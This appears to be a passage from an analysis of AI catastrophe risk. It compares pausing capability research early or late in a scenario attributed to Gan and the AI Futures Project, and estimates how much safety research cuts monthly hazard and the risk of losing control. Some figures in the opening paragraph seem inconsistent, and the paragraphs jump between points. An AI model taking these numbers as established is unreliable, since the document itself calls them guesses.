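In the example with a hazard of 0.5% a month and a total of 0.39, a one-month pause at the start must remove at least 1.3% of later hazard to lower the total. In Gan's scenario, the first model's hazard is only 0.24% a month and later hazard totals 1.39, so the pause has to remove only 0.17% of it, about a fiftieth of what Gan assumes. A pause at the start would therefore help even if safety research were far less productive than the AI Futures Project's numbers imply.

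Near the end, the model in use is dangerous and there is little hazard left to prevent, so a pause with the normal amount of safety research increases the risk if it begins after month 15.9. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants most of the delay to come late, when AI systems could do much of the safety work themselves. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of what people learn early goes out of date. The best time to begin a year's pause, with capability research switched to safety, then moves from the start to month 9.2. But waiting until then lowers the total risk only slightly, from 30% with an immediate pause to 27%. Late delay is worth more if the danger continues after the transition.

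If companies paused all capability progress for two to three months at the start of Gan's scenario, the total risk would fall from 75% to between 66% and 69%. Four to six such pauses would add up to a year, about as long as the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up. A rule that only stopped companies from using their newest model for research would probably reduce the risk less, because they could keep using older ones.

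Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Amodei argues that today's models make the research far more productive than it was a few years ago, which is encouraging, but he doesn't give a number. The 8.3% a month comes entirely from the AI Futures Project's guess that a safety regime could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. A guess of 60% instead of 40% would give about 3.6% a month. At that rate, an early pause would still be worthwhile, but no rule could keep both the ceiling and the deadline.

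Researchers could test whether safety knowledge lasts by applying methods developed on one model, unchanged, to a much stronger one and measuring how much of the protection remains. If half of it disappears over the whole transition, learn-then-replay no longer provides both promised benefits, even at 8.3% a month. The test would cover only failures that researchers can safely observe, so they would still have to judge how far the result applied to a loss of control.
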